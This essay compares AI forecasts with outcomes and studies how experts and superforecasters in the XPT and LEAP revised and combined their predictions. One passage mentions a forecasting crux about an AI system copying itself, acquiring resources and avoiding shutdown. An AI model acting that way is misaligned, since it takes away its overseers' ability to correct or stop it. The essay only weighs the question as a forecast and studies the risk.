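The forecasters in the online AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI analyzed, made a similar mistake. They gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did. Many forecasters had argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered models that give meaningful help to anyone with basic training, and the forecasters didn't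 expect models to do that either.

The rating is OpenAI's own judgment of what its models can do. It is weaker evidence of how likely an attack is, so a forecaster who underestimated the rating may still have a reasonable view of the danger.

### A survey with forecasts for 2025

The rest of the AI Digest survey is useful because the year it covered is over and all but one of its questions have clear answers. Most of the 421 respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience with AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. As a group, the respondents were closer to junior specialists than to a typical expert panel or a group of superforecasters. Half of all respondents expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

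| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
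| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Forecasters who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified had sensible reasons, including that companies were training specifically for it and that scores had already reached 72%. On Cybench, some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because strong hacking abilities would attract scrutiny.

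Forecasters' largest error was on revenue. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI thinks about $6.4 billion would have been right for the end of that year. The outdated figure explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

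These relatively inexperienced respondents did better on FrontierMath than many members of LEAP later would, which suggests that accuracy doesn't depend only on credentials and general forecasting records. However, they may not have done better because they expected fast progress. Respondents who thought human-level machines would arrive by 2030 were slightly less accurate overall than those who expected them later, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

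Individual results also don't settle whether domain experts or generalists forecast AI progress more accurately. In a field of 421, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who specializes in AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. Both are excellent results.

### LEAP forecasts against outcomes

LEAP should eventually provide better evidence, because hundreds of experts and superforecasters answer the same questions with set dates. FRI does not appear to have published a full report on the panel's accuracy by late 2026. The closest substitute is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined LEAP in August 2025, compared his and other panelists' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The table combines his figures with FRI's figures on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test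 of hard programming problems.

| Quantity | Forecast | Latest reading | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted share of work tasks, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Date passed |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% | Interim |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% in September 2026 | Interim |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | Interim |
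| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 | Interim |

METR is an organization that evaluates AI models. Its 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

Every forecast in the table was too low or looks likely to be, but four of the five comparisons use interim scores. A best score can't fall, so readers can confirm as early as April that a December forecast was too low, but they have to wait until December to confirm that one was too high. Underestimates will therefore show up first, even if forecasters are wrong equally often in both directions. This makes the uniform pattern weaker evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate progress, although the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large to dismiss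 this way.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that panelists answered the programming question between November 20 and December 20, 2025. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025, which may come from a different set of problems.

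A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the jump in the best score from one to five overstates the advance over what models could already do. With so few problems, a score of 33% is also compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere between about 15% and 58%.

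None of this justifies the 14% forecast, because the question was about the best score any model would achieve. When many companies test many models on a short exam, luck alone will raise the best score. Forecasters should have allowed for this by predicting a higher score than they expected from a typical leading model, which takes statistical sense more than programming knowledge.

The METR forecasts may have partly tested who was up to date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP included METR's time horizon in a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. If Todd's figures come from that survey, most panelists expected AI to reach by December a level it reached in April, the month the survey opened. Todd expected a time horizon of six hours by the end of the year and thinks this is on track.

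Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts were closer but still too low, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The XPT also found that superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did, but Todd's conclusion isn't fully independent confirmation. When LEAP's experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts usually predict more progress, so they will be more accurate in almost any period when AI progress exceeds expectations. Todd also chose which forecasts to check, and his own were among them.

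Forecasts can also differ more within each group than between the two groups. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected at least 60% by 2030, almost twice the median expert's 33%. An organizer who could identify those superforecasters in advance would have gained far more by choosing them than by replacing superforecasters with experts.

Todd gives two reasons for his early misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the faster and slower trends. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points. He now thinks that when scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has recently doubled its score may soon double it again. Good forecasters, whether domain experts or generalists, could make both mistakes.

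### AI researchers on unsolved mathematics

Specialists may also have missed by a wide margin. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, according to Todd, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof, which could take several years, so the forecast remains unresolved. If the proof holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

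Todd also did badly, giving such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". With thousands of public predictions about AI, someone was likely to be right, so one success isn't a good reason for an organizer to recruit more technology executives.

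### Where forecasters expected too much

Some forecasters have been too optimistic, and they tend to be people with close ties to AI. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 had come true. The four that failed were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
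- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The site collects the loudest predictions, so a low success rate is unsurprising. It also gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so a prediction that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that never does. Todd looks at the delay instead, and thinks that what company leaders expected in six months has typically taken six to 18. In one near miss from *2025 in AI predictions*, a forecaster predicted that a model as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025, and a DeepSeek model with similar scores appeared in the fourth.

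Hinton's missed forecast about radiologists is harder to excuse as a short delay. He helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI, but whether hospitals still need radiologists also depends on regulation, liability and everything radiologists do besides reading images, and machine learning expertise doesn't cover most of this.

The detailed scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They prefer this figure, which averages over categories, but treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July 2026 their preliminary estimate had risen from 65% to 75%.

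Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The same forecasters can therefore overestimate technical progress while underestimating how much customers will pay for it.

A more basic objection is that benchmarks are the wrong thing to forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He argues that both forecasts greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice. At an 80% success rate, the task length in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied. Naam attributes part of the gap to benchmarks favoring tidy tasks that a computer can mark right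 or wrong.

If he is right, the experts' lead on benchmarks may not carry over to forecasts of useful work, where the superforecasters' caution could be an advantage. The few practical measures so far don't clearly support this. Revenue and the share of work done with AI have risen faster than forecasters expected, although Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

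## Whether experts and generalists learn from each other

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the XPT by more than the experts did, so they would have scored better on the AI questions if the experts had persuaded them. FRI designed the tournament to make such persuasion possible by putting the two groups on the same teams and paying people for good arguments.

### How the XPT brought the two groups together

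Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the tournament's four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
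3. FRI merged the teams, so superforecasters and experts worked together for the first time, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

The first stage is useful to researchers because it records what people thought before any discussion. But by the time the experts and generalists met, each group had discussed the questions among themselves. Someone who has spent weeks defending a forecast among like-minded teammates may be harder to persuade.

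Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk and a random subset of the shorter-run questions. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI paid cash prizes to the winners. These prizes rewarded arguments that teammates liked, not necessarily ones that changed their forecasts. For example, someone could have won votes by clearly stating what the rest of the team already believed.

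### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

FRI could pay for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. But few people would work harder for a $10 bonus paid in 2100, and nobody would be alive to collect one for correctly predicting human extinction. So for long-run questions, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues for this method and proposes challenging top forecasters to predict each other's judgments on topics that are hard to score objectively.

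XPT participants first gave their own probability. They then predicted what superforecasters and experts would say, without seeing those answers. Suppose someone put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 10%, but predicted medians of 0.5% for superforecasters and 4% for experts. If the actual medians were 0.4% and 3%, this person would score well, and the 10% would not affect the score.

The reward therefore gave people a reason to understand the other side but no direct reason to revise their own forecasts. Karger calls people's own probabilities "unincentivised", and FRI's published medians come mainly from them.

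The method makes sense if participants have to predict the forecasts of well-informed people, because guessing what careful forecasters will conclude requires working through much of the same evidence. It would fail with a badly chosen group. Karger points out that someone predicting a random New Yorker's answer to a complex question might sensibly say 50%, whatever the truth.

FRI tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, divided into three groups of 500. One group received no reward for its forecasts, another was paid for accuracy, and the third was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger as saying that both paid groups did better than the unpaid one, and about equally well. But the test used short-run questions, on which superforecasters have a good record, and nobody knows whether their forecasts are a good target for questions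 about 2100.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the XPT who was more worried about AI than most, wrote an account of the tournament that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He thought reciprocal scoring encouraged groupthink and might have discouraged people from using evidence that is hard to explain or verify. He also thought the incentives were weak enough that people may have ignored them.

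Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other people's forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters. According to Hadshar, the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their advantage may come from familiarity rather than better judgment.

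In both groups, people who were good at this task tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. The median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the AI experts who ranked in the top fifth, compared with 3% among all AI experts. This is at most weak evidence for the lower figure, because the top fifth contained only five AI experts and because people tend to assume that others think as they do, which helps anyone whose opinions are already close to the median.

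### How far the forecasts moved

Karger and colleagues found that after four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The table shows the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction (defined in the tournament as fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100.

| | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
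| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' forecast divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' forecast was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Both groups lowered their forecasts, and the gap narrowed only because the experts lowered theirs by more.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, works on odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If both groups hear the same news and consider it equally strong evidence, the rule multiplies their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. In the XPT, the experts' odds fell to 48% of their original level and the superforecasters' to 76%, so shared news that both groups read in the same way can't explain the whole change.

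Persuasion may explain some of the remaining difference. Karger also suggests that the news at the time may have reassured the experts in particular, because more people were paying attention to AI safety. He told Rodriguez and Harris that the convergence is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful when people have spent months on the same teams.

Dropout makes changes in belief harder to measure, since about half of the experts but only a fifth of the superforecasters left early. The final medians cover 29 of the 32 AI experts and 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they probably include the last answers of people who had already left and never saw the later arguments. Karger considers dropout a big problem for studying how beliefs changed, though he thinks the people who left would not have changed their minds much anyway.

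Participants may also learn something without changing the median forecast, if some raise their estimates and others lower them. An expert who took part recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates of risk by mentioning considerations they had missed and correcting misreadings of the questions. Karger saw similar exchanges, in which someone pointed out a key fact and the other person revised a forecast. In less successful exchanges, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

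Later news didn't change the forecasts much either. FRI contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten reports that most kept their forecasts.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger and colleagues say this result would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents who methodically weighed evidence. Such agents would treat a careful colleague's different answer as evidence. The result is less puzzling if people mostly look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when they run little risk of being embarrassed by a mistake. That risk is lower for forecasts about 2100 than for forecasts about 2024, because nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100.

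Two findings support this explanation. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

The extreme long-run forecasts could have another cause, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses human abilities would reasonably give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger himself notes that the start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people can agree about the next few years and still disagree about the century. The misjudgment of other people's views is better evidence, because months of discussion should have corrected it. But both findings concern the most worried participants, so they don't explain why superforecasters resisted the experts' arguments.

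The Good Judgment Project provides some indirect evidence that prompt feedback helps teammates learn from each other. Working in teams made its forecasters more accurate, and most of its questions closed within months, so teammates soon learned whose arguments had been right. But the project's questions differed from the XPT's in many other ways, so prompt feedback may not be the main reason teamwork helped there.

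Even complete agreement about when AGI will arrive would also leave most of the disagreement in place. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the AI experts' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, up from the 2% they had given for AI-caused extinction without that assumption. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, which left the experts' median six times as high.

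Some participants blame the way FRI ran the tournament. One recalled that superforecasters and experts started talking only after months of work, when people were already putting in less effort, and that FRI didn't require anyone to post in the forum at that point. The same participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. The order of the tournament's stages explains the late contact, but the effect of team loyalty is a guess.

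Another participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complex subjects and had wanted to arrange calls. Karger partly agrees. He read many of the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". FRI didn't put people in a room, require video calls or guide their arguments, and he now thinks more structure would have helped.

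McCluskey thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thin and would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman abilities. Karger also says FRI should have asked fewer questions. McCluskey recalls that discussion produced very little after the first couple of weeks, which suggests that more time alone would not have changed the result.

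The experts may also have known too little to teach the superforecasters much. According to Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey wrote that he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and FRI says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. If he is right about the teams he saw, their superforecasters had little reason to defer to the experts.

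McCluskey had his best success when he shared a specific piece of technical knowledge. A teammate considered it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect, so McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for causal reasoning. The teammate then accepted that the problem might be solvable, but he probably had other, similar doubts that the two never discussed. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

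The AI experts were also outnumbered. On the question about AI-caused extinction, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts gave answers, and the experts were more likely to drop out. McCluskey suspects this created mild peer pressure against the experts' position. That would help explain why the experts moved more, but not why the superforecasters moved away from them.

It's also possible that people don't have precise beliefs about such small probabilities. In a separate survey, members of the public first gave a median probability of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. After FRI showed them the probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. That is a 600,000-fold change, compared with a twofold change in the AI experts' answer after four months of argument.

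The public may have been copying the examples rather than thinking more carefully. When FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining one. As of September 2024, FRI hadn't tried this with experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities. If their answers also depended heavily on such examples, the disagreement between 3% and 0.38% would partly reflect how people use numbers.

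### The cost of the largest AI experiment

Discussion seems to have changed experts' minds on one AI question, the cost of computing for the largest AI experiment. McCluskey reports that domain experts lowered their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million, and that forecasts converged more on this question than on most others about AI.

McCluskey doesn't say which year these figures are for, but it is most likely 2030. The experts' final median for 2024 was only $60 million. The 2030 forecasts he gives are closer to $180 million, at $156 million from participants concerned about AI and $100 million from skeptics.

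Very few experts probably answered this question. A similar one, about the amount of computing in the largest experiment, drew answers from 33 superforecasters, 2 AI experts and 5 other experts. With only two AI experts, the median is the midpoint between their answers. If one said $100 million throughout and the other went from $19.9 billion to $260 million, the median would fall from $10 billion to $180 million. One person changing an answer, perhaps after misreading the question, could therefore produce the entire drop.

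The new forecast of $180 million in 2030 looks too low. Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4, released in 2023, at $63 million. That year, McCluskey saw an estimate of up to $150 million for a model Anthropic was planning. Costs would have to grow only 16% a year from GPT-4's $63 million to reach the new forecast. They grew about 140% a year between GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4. Even the original $10 billion forecast required growth of only about 106% a year.

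Nobody can score the 2030 forecast yet, and $10 billion could prove too high. If the largest experiment costs about $1.3 billion, both forecasts will be wrong by the same factor. If it costs more, the $10 billion forecast will be closer by that measure. This seems likely, given how much large technology companies were already investing by 2025.

Discussion therefore probably moved the experts away from the truth on this question, although the arguments for low costs were reasonable at the time. An organizer who judged a mixed team by how much its members came to agree would have counted this discussion as a success.

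### A second attempt with 22 people

FRI's later project with 22 forecasters tested whether people would converge if they concentrated on one subject. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and focused on the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

Eleven participants were skeptical of the risk and eleven were concerned about it. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given very low forecasts in the XPT. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in the effective altruism movement.

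The format avoided several of the XPT's problems. Participants discussed a single topic, talked on video calls as well as online, and worked with the other side without first spending months on separate teams. They also read background material and heard from outside experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

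The two groups still didn't converge much. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the change had little to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well but didn't find them convincing, so lack of understanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

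FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, though, and they were probably harder to persuade than a typical expert or superforecaster. The project is therefore good evidence that people can keep firm opinions about AI risk after a well-run debate, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a mixed team whose members were chosen for skill and knowledge.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

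The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most would have an answer by 2030. FRI gives an example of how a useful crux might work for someone who puts the risk at 25%. This person thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen. If it does, the forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast will rise to 29.7%. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the current forecast:

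0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average of the forecasts a forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, has to match the current forecast, since anyone who expects to become more worried on balance should already be more worried. A good crux is therefore a question whose answer could move a forecast a long way, in a direction the forecaster can't predict.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI looked at a typical pair of participants, one from each group, whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. The pair expected the answer to narrow this gap to about 21.5 points, or by about 5%.

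Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the skeptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. If it were made, their forecast of a catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's. If it weren't, the concerned group would become somewhat less worried, because years would have passed without the danger they expected.

Several cruxes together might have a larger effect than any single one. FRI asked about them individually because 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. People may also be wrong about how they would react. A skeptic who says today that a dangerous AI system would raise their estimate of the risk to 1% might give a different number after seeing one.

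The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real examples of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both groups. Scoring more benchmark forecasts may therefore show who predicts AI progress well but settle little of the disagreement about catastrophe.

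The project did clarify what the two groups disagreed about. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40% respectively, to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

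Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about how the world works. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Neither side could refute the other by citing a fact.

Knowing this could help an organizer even if nobody revises a forecast. A ministry that learns its advisers disagree mainly about timing can ask which precautions make sense on either timetable. Advisers may also agree on what to do. In the XPT, Hadshar and FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these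 risks, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in their final answers.

### Agreement without debate

Experts and superforecasters can also agree without persuading each other. In the XPT, both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%. Karger thinks they agreed because scientists have a reasonable idea of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The two groups could start from much the same base rate.

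Something similar may have happened with forecasts of AGI. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters had expected a related milestone later than the experts did. They gave 2060 as the year an AI system would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human in conversation. The experts gave 2045, according to Astral Codex Ten.

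LEAP doesn't put experts and superforecasters on joint teams, so structured debate can't explain why their forecast dates are so close. Both groups had seen rapid AI progress since 2022 and could read the same benchmark results and published forecasts. Superforecasters may have learned from experts by reading their work rather than by working with them. But the XPT and LEAP used different questions and different experts, so the change in the gap between the two groups can't be measured precisely.

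Because the forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, two groups could also give the same median date while disagreeing about how likely AGI is by then. Suppose one group thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and another thinks 50%. If both give a conditional median of 2050, the first group puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% and the second at 25%.

If the two groups reached similar conclusions from the same evidence, an organizer has less to gain from mixing them. Suppose AGI arrives in 2035. The experts' median would be 15 years too late and the superforecasters' 12, giving squared errors of 225 and 144. The average of the two forecasts would be 13.5 years too late, with a squared error of about 182. This is only about 1% lower than the average of the two groups' squared errors, and it is higher than the superforecasters' own.

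When teammates share what they know, each person's forecast may improve, but their errors also become more alike, so averaging the forecasts helps less. Discussion is therefore worthwhile only if it improves individual forecasts enough to make up for this loss.

Mixed teams have more to gain where the two groups still disagree, as LEAP's experts and superforecasters do about driverless cars. A team might discover whether the experts know something about the technology that the superforecasters missed, or the superforecasters have thought harder about permits and prices.

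## Whether composition or the method of combining matters more

Experts and generalists who don't persuade each other can still contribute to one forecast if somebody combines their answers. Skeptics about mixing think accuracy depends mostly on how this is done, and that a good formula will produce a good forecast from almost any group of careful people. The Good Judgment Project gives them some support, since its forecasts were less accurate than the intelligence analysts' market under one formula and much more accurate under another.

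The XPT also seems to suggest that combining forecasts matters more than who makes them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly 1 standard deviation over individual forecasts, while the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. If individual accuracy follows a bell curve, an organizer could have used the median to beat about 84% of participants without knowing anything about them.

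### What the two figures measure

The first figure compares a crowd with an individual, and the second compares the typical accuracy of one group's members with another's. Neither compares a crowd of experts or a crowd of superforecasters with a mixed crowd of the same size, so the two figures don't show that the formula matters five times as much as the composition of the group.

A crowd made up only of experts would also beat its typical member. In the earlier illustration with correlated errors, averaging ten experts instead of using one cut the expected squared error from 1 to 0.64, and replacing half of the ten with generalists cut it further to 0.49. Averaging reduced the error more than mixing did, but mixing still removed almost a quarter of what remained. So a large gain from averaging doesn't rule out a worthwhile gain from composition.

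The 0.18 figure also covers every subject in the tournament. Experts were closer on the four AI outcomes, and superforecasters were closer on the two climate outcomes. Differences like these can cancel out in an overall score, but an organizer recruiting for AI questions cares only about the AI results.

The median forecasts did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that they beat a forecast of no change. A median, like a mean, doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. Recruiting different people helps with such an error only if some of them err in the opposite direction.

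### How much a simple average can gain

The XPT's AI questions give an idea of how much mixing could improve a pooled forecast without any discussion. Averaging two groups' forecasts produces a Brier score that is lower than the average of the groups' scores by the square of half the gap between their forecasts. For an improvement of 0.02, the forecasts have to differ by about 28 percentage points on a typical question.

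On the four AI outcomes, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts differed by 6 to 23 percentage points. The experts' average Brier score was 0.584 and the superforecasters' was 0.819. A mixed pool would have scored 0.695, just under 0.007 better than the average of the two groups' scores. Mixing would therefore have removed about 1% of the error, compared with almost a quarter in the illustration, so the illustration probably overstated the benefit of mixing.

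A simple average can beat the better group by at most this gain, and it achieves the full gain only when both groups are equally accurate. On these questions, choosing the more accurate group mattered far more than diversity, though nobody in 2022 could be sure which group that was. Unless experts and generalists disagree much more on other questions, any large benefit from mixing them must come from discussion between them or from a better formula than the simple average.

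### Mean or median

Suppose three superforecasters give an AI development probabilities of 2%, 3% and 5%, and three experts give it 8%, 10% and 60%. The mean of the six forecasts is 14.7% and the median is 6.5%. The median is the safer choice if the last expert misread the question, but it discards the most valuable answer in the pool if that expert knows about an unpublished result.

The virologist in the smallpox example barely moved the mean and would not have moved a median at all. An organizer who recruits specialists for rare knowledge and then takes the median should let them talk to the rest of the team first.

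The method of combining forecasts also depends on the type of question. By default, Metaculus takes the median of the forecasters' probabilities on yes-or-no questions. On multiple-choice questions it rescales the medians, because they may not add up to 100%. For numerical questions it averages the forecasters' whole probability distributions. If experts expect a benchmark score near 80 and generalists expect one near 40, this average keeps both possibilities, whereas averaging only their best guesses would give 60, a score neither group considers likely.

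### Equal weight for people or for groups

A plain median weights every person equally, so the larger group has more influence. The question about AI-caused extinction by 2100 drew answers from 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts and about 44 other experts. Superforecasters made up 55% of this pool and AI experts 18%.

With 161 answers, the median is the 81st from the bottom. Even if all 73 experts had given higher answers than every superforecaster, the 81st answer would still have been a superforecaster's, and the experts could have raised their forecasts to 50% or 90% without changing the median.

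Averaging the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' median of 3%, which gives the two groups equal weight, produces a forecast of 1.69%. The median of all participants is about 1%, excluding a few who answered exactly zero.

On this question, the choice of formula mattered even more than the choice of group. The nonzero answers, expressed as a risk per year, had a mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of about 0.0055%. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so a single zero would make it zero.) The mean was about 22 times the geometric mean, while the AI experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters'.

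The formulas give different results because the answers were so spread out. About one in twenty answers was one in a million or lower, and another one in twenty was 37% or higher. A few high answers dominate the mean, and a few tiny ones pull down the geometric mean. On an ordinary AI question, with forecasts between perhaps 5% and 60%, the formulas will usually agree much more closely. It's impossible to say which formula was most accurate about extinction, and a formula that changes a forecast a lot doesn't necessarily improve it.

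Giving groups equal weight can make a forecast less reliable when one group is small. Only 33 superforecasters and 2 AI experts answered the optional question about computing in the largest AI experiment. With equal group weights, each expert would count as much as 16.5 superforecasters. If everyone's errors were independent and equally large, the weighted average of these 35 forecasts would be about as noisy as a plain average of 7 or 8. An organizer who wants experts to have half the influence needs to recruit enough of them and keep them until the end.

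### Weights based on past accuracy

Another option is to give more weight to people or groups with better records. Suppose the experts' combined forecast has an error variance of a, the generalists' has an error variance of b, and the covariance between their errors is c. If neither group is biased, the weight on the experts that minimizes the expected squared error is:

(b − c) / (a + b − 2c)

With illustrative values of 1 for a, 1.5 for b and 0.8 for c, the expected squared error is lowest when the experts get 78% of the weight. It is then 0.96, only about 4% below the error of 1 for the experts alone. Equal weights give an error of 1.03, which is worse than leaving the generalists out.

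The weights are also sensitive to the covariance. If c is 1 instead of 0.8, the experts should get all the weight. At 1.1 they should get 133%, which means subtracting part of the generalists' forecast. These three covariances correspond to correlations of about 0.65, 0.82 and 0.90. With 30 past questions, an organizer could easily estimate a true correlation of 0.8 as anything from about 0.6 to 0.9. An organizer would probably need hundreds of resolved questions to rely on such weights, and few have that many on AI.

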